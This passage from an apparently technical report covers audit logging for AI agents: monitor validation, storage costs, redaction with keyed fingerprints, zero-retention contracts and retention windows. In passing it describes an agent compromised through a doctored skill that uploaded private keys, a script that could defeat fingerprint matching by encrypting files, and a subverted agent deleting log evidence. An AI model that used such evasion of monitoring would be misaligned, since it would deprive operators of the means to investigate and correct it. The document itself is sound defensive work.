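In the earlier formula, the probability that the system recorded a visible event was below one, and customers could not tell this from their settings. An operator can estimate this probability by having an agent open test files in many ordinary ways and counting the log entries. If *n* independent accesses all appear in the log, the true share of missing entries is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 accesses, that limit is 1%. The test covers only the kinds of request the operator thought to try, and the operator would have to repeat it because updates can introduce new faults. Validating monitors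 is one of the ten practices in the US guidance.

### What six months of records would cost to store

Storage cost is a common reason to keep less data. It is a weak reason for text but a much stronger one for traces of what a processor did. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agent tasks a day on 20 machines and keeps all records for 183 days. Each task takes 40 steps and produces a final log of 100,000 tokens, the length Huo and colleagues give for long software tasks. At about four bytes per token, one log is 400 kilobytes, and six months of logs come to 73 gigabytes.

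Storing each request to the model in full takes more space because every request repeats the conversation so far. If each step adds 2,500 tokens, the requests in one run contain

*2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,500 × 820 = 2.05 million tokens,*

or about 8.2 megabytes. This is around 20 times the size of the log, though most of it is repetition. A recorder could store each passage once and note which requests included it.

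The estimates for finer traces use daily volumes that Ji and colleagues measured for Rain on a desktop computer and Zeng and colleagues measured for PalanTír on a server. The costs are based on an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month for plain cloud storage.

| Record | Size | Total after six months | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log with full results | 0.4 MB per run | 73 GB | About $1.50 |
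| Every request to the model in full | 8.2 MB per run | 1.5 TB | $30 |
| System calls and the inputs needed for replay | 2.5–4 GB per machine per day | 9–15 TB | $180–$290 |
| Branch traces | 98–112 GB per machine per day | 359–410 TB | $7,200–$8,200 |

Real costs could be several times higher. Services that index logs for quick searching typically charge far more than plain storage services. Machines that run 50 agent tasks a day may also produce more data than the computers in those studies, and some transcripts from the July incident ran to millions of tokens. Compression would lower the costs.

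Even so, an operator that can afford 1,000 long agent runs a day can almost certainly afford to store their text. That is less certain for branch traces, but keeping them for 14 days instead of 183 would reduce the monthly bill to between $550 and $630.

### Private data and stolen secrets

Privacy is a much better reason to keep less log data. Prompts can include medical questions, legal advice and drafts that the user never sent. If an agent reads a mailbox, its log also contains messages from people who have never used the agent and don't know the log exists. EU data protection law requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have yet to examine in depth how to balance this requirement against the value of logs as evidence.

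Tool results can contain passwords, access tokens and customer records. A complete log kept for investigations gathers them in one place, so a thief who copies it may get more data than the attack under investigation exposed.

Redaction removes sensitive values before the software saves a log entry. If the software deletes them without a replacement, an investigator may not be able to tell which password an agent sent or whether it sent the same one twice. The software can instead replace each value with a keyed fingerprint, a short code that it calculates from the value and a secret key. The same password always gets the same code, but someone who steals the log can't test guesses against the code without the key.

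In the stolen-key example, the investigator could see that the file curl opened and the data it uploaded had the same fingerprint, without seeing the private key. This works only if the recorder detects the value in both places, and the script could prevent the match by compressing or encrypting the file. Fingerprints also make it harder to link incidents between companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly through shared credentials. Those credentials would have had different fingerprints in each company's logs unless both companies had computed them with the same secret key.

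Redaction should generally leave destinations, file names and commands intact, because investigators depend on them. Even these can be sensitive, as when a file name includes a patient's name. The operator can't redact everything on a web page except the instructions an attacker hid there, because a program that could reliably recognize those instructions would already have prevented most prompt injections.

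### Zero-retention contracts

Some companies deal with the risk through zero data retention contracts, under which a model provider doesn't store prompts and replies, with exceptions that vary by provider. This leaves fewer places from which the data can leak, but it also removes a copy that an investigator might have asked for. Robinson reports that the US attorney general's memo specifically names zero data retention, and that prosecutors are to assess whether companies can justify it.

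Under a zero-retention contract, the customer can still keep its own copy. The software around the model handles each prompt before the model receives it and each tool call before it runs, so Darinor argues that it can record both without new infrastructure between the agent and the model. If the customer chose zero retention to keep data away from the provider, it can store a copy on its own servers and still meet that aim. But if it promised its clients that nobody would store their text, keeping a copy would break that promise.

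If the provider returns the model's full reasoning only in encrypted form, the customer will not have a readable copy. Under zero retention, the provider may not have one either.

### Keeping full records briefly and in few hands

An operator can limit the exposure by keeping the full record for a short time and extending that time after an alert. The main risk is that nobody notices the compromise before the deadline. As a rough model, assume that the time until discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days. If the operator keeps full records for *T* days, the share of compromises discovered in time is

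*1 − e^(−T/m).*

| Mean time to discovery | Full records kept 14 days | Full records kept 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 30 days | 37% | 99.8% |
| 180 days | 7% | 64% |

These delays are invented, and real ones won't follow the formula exactly. But the last row shows why an operator can't rely on alerts alone. Silent compromises take the longest to find and don't trigger an extension. An operator could keep the full text for a few weeks and a smaller record of commands, destinations, file names and memory writes for a year or more. If an alert came in time, the operator would have to suspend automatic deletion for the affected agent and any agents it had exchanged messages with, since the cause might be in another agent's transcript.

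Access restrictions protect the data that remains. The operator can encrypt the full record, require two people to approve opening it, and log each access. The agent should be able to add entries but not read, change or delete old ones. Otherwise a subverted agent could search its log for secrets or remove the evidence of the attack.

Pustozerova and colleagues warn that where the law requires incident reports, an attacker might compromise an agent just to make its owner disclose confidential information in the report. They therefore distinguish the evidence an operator preserves from the part it discloses. For the stolen-key incident, a public report could describe a doctored skill that uploaded private keys, while the prompts, the user's files and the names of the affected machines stayed in the restricted log.
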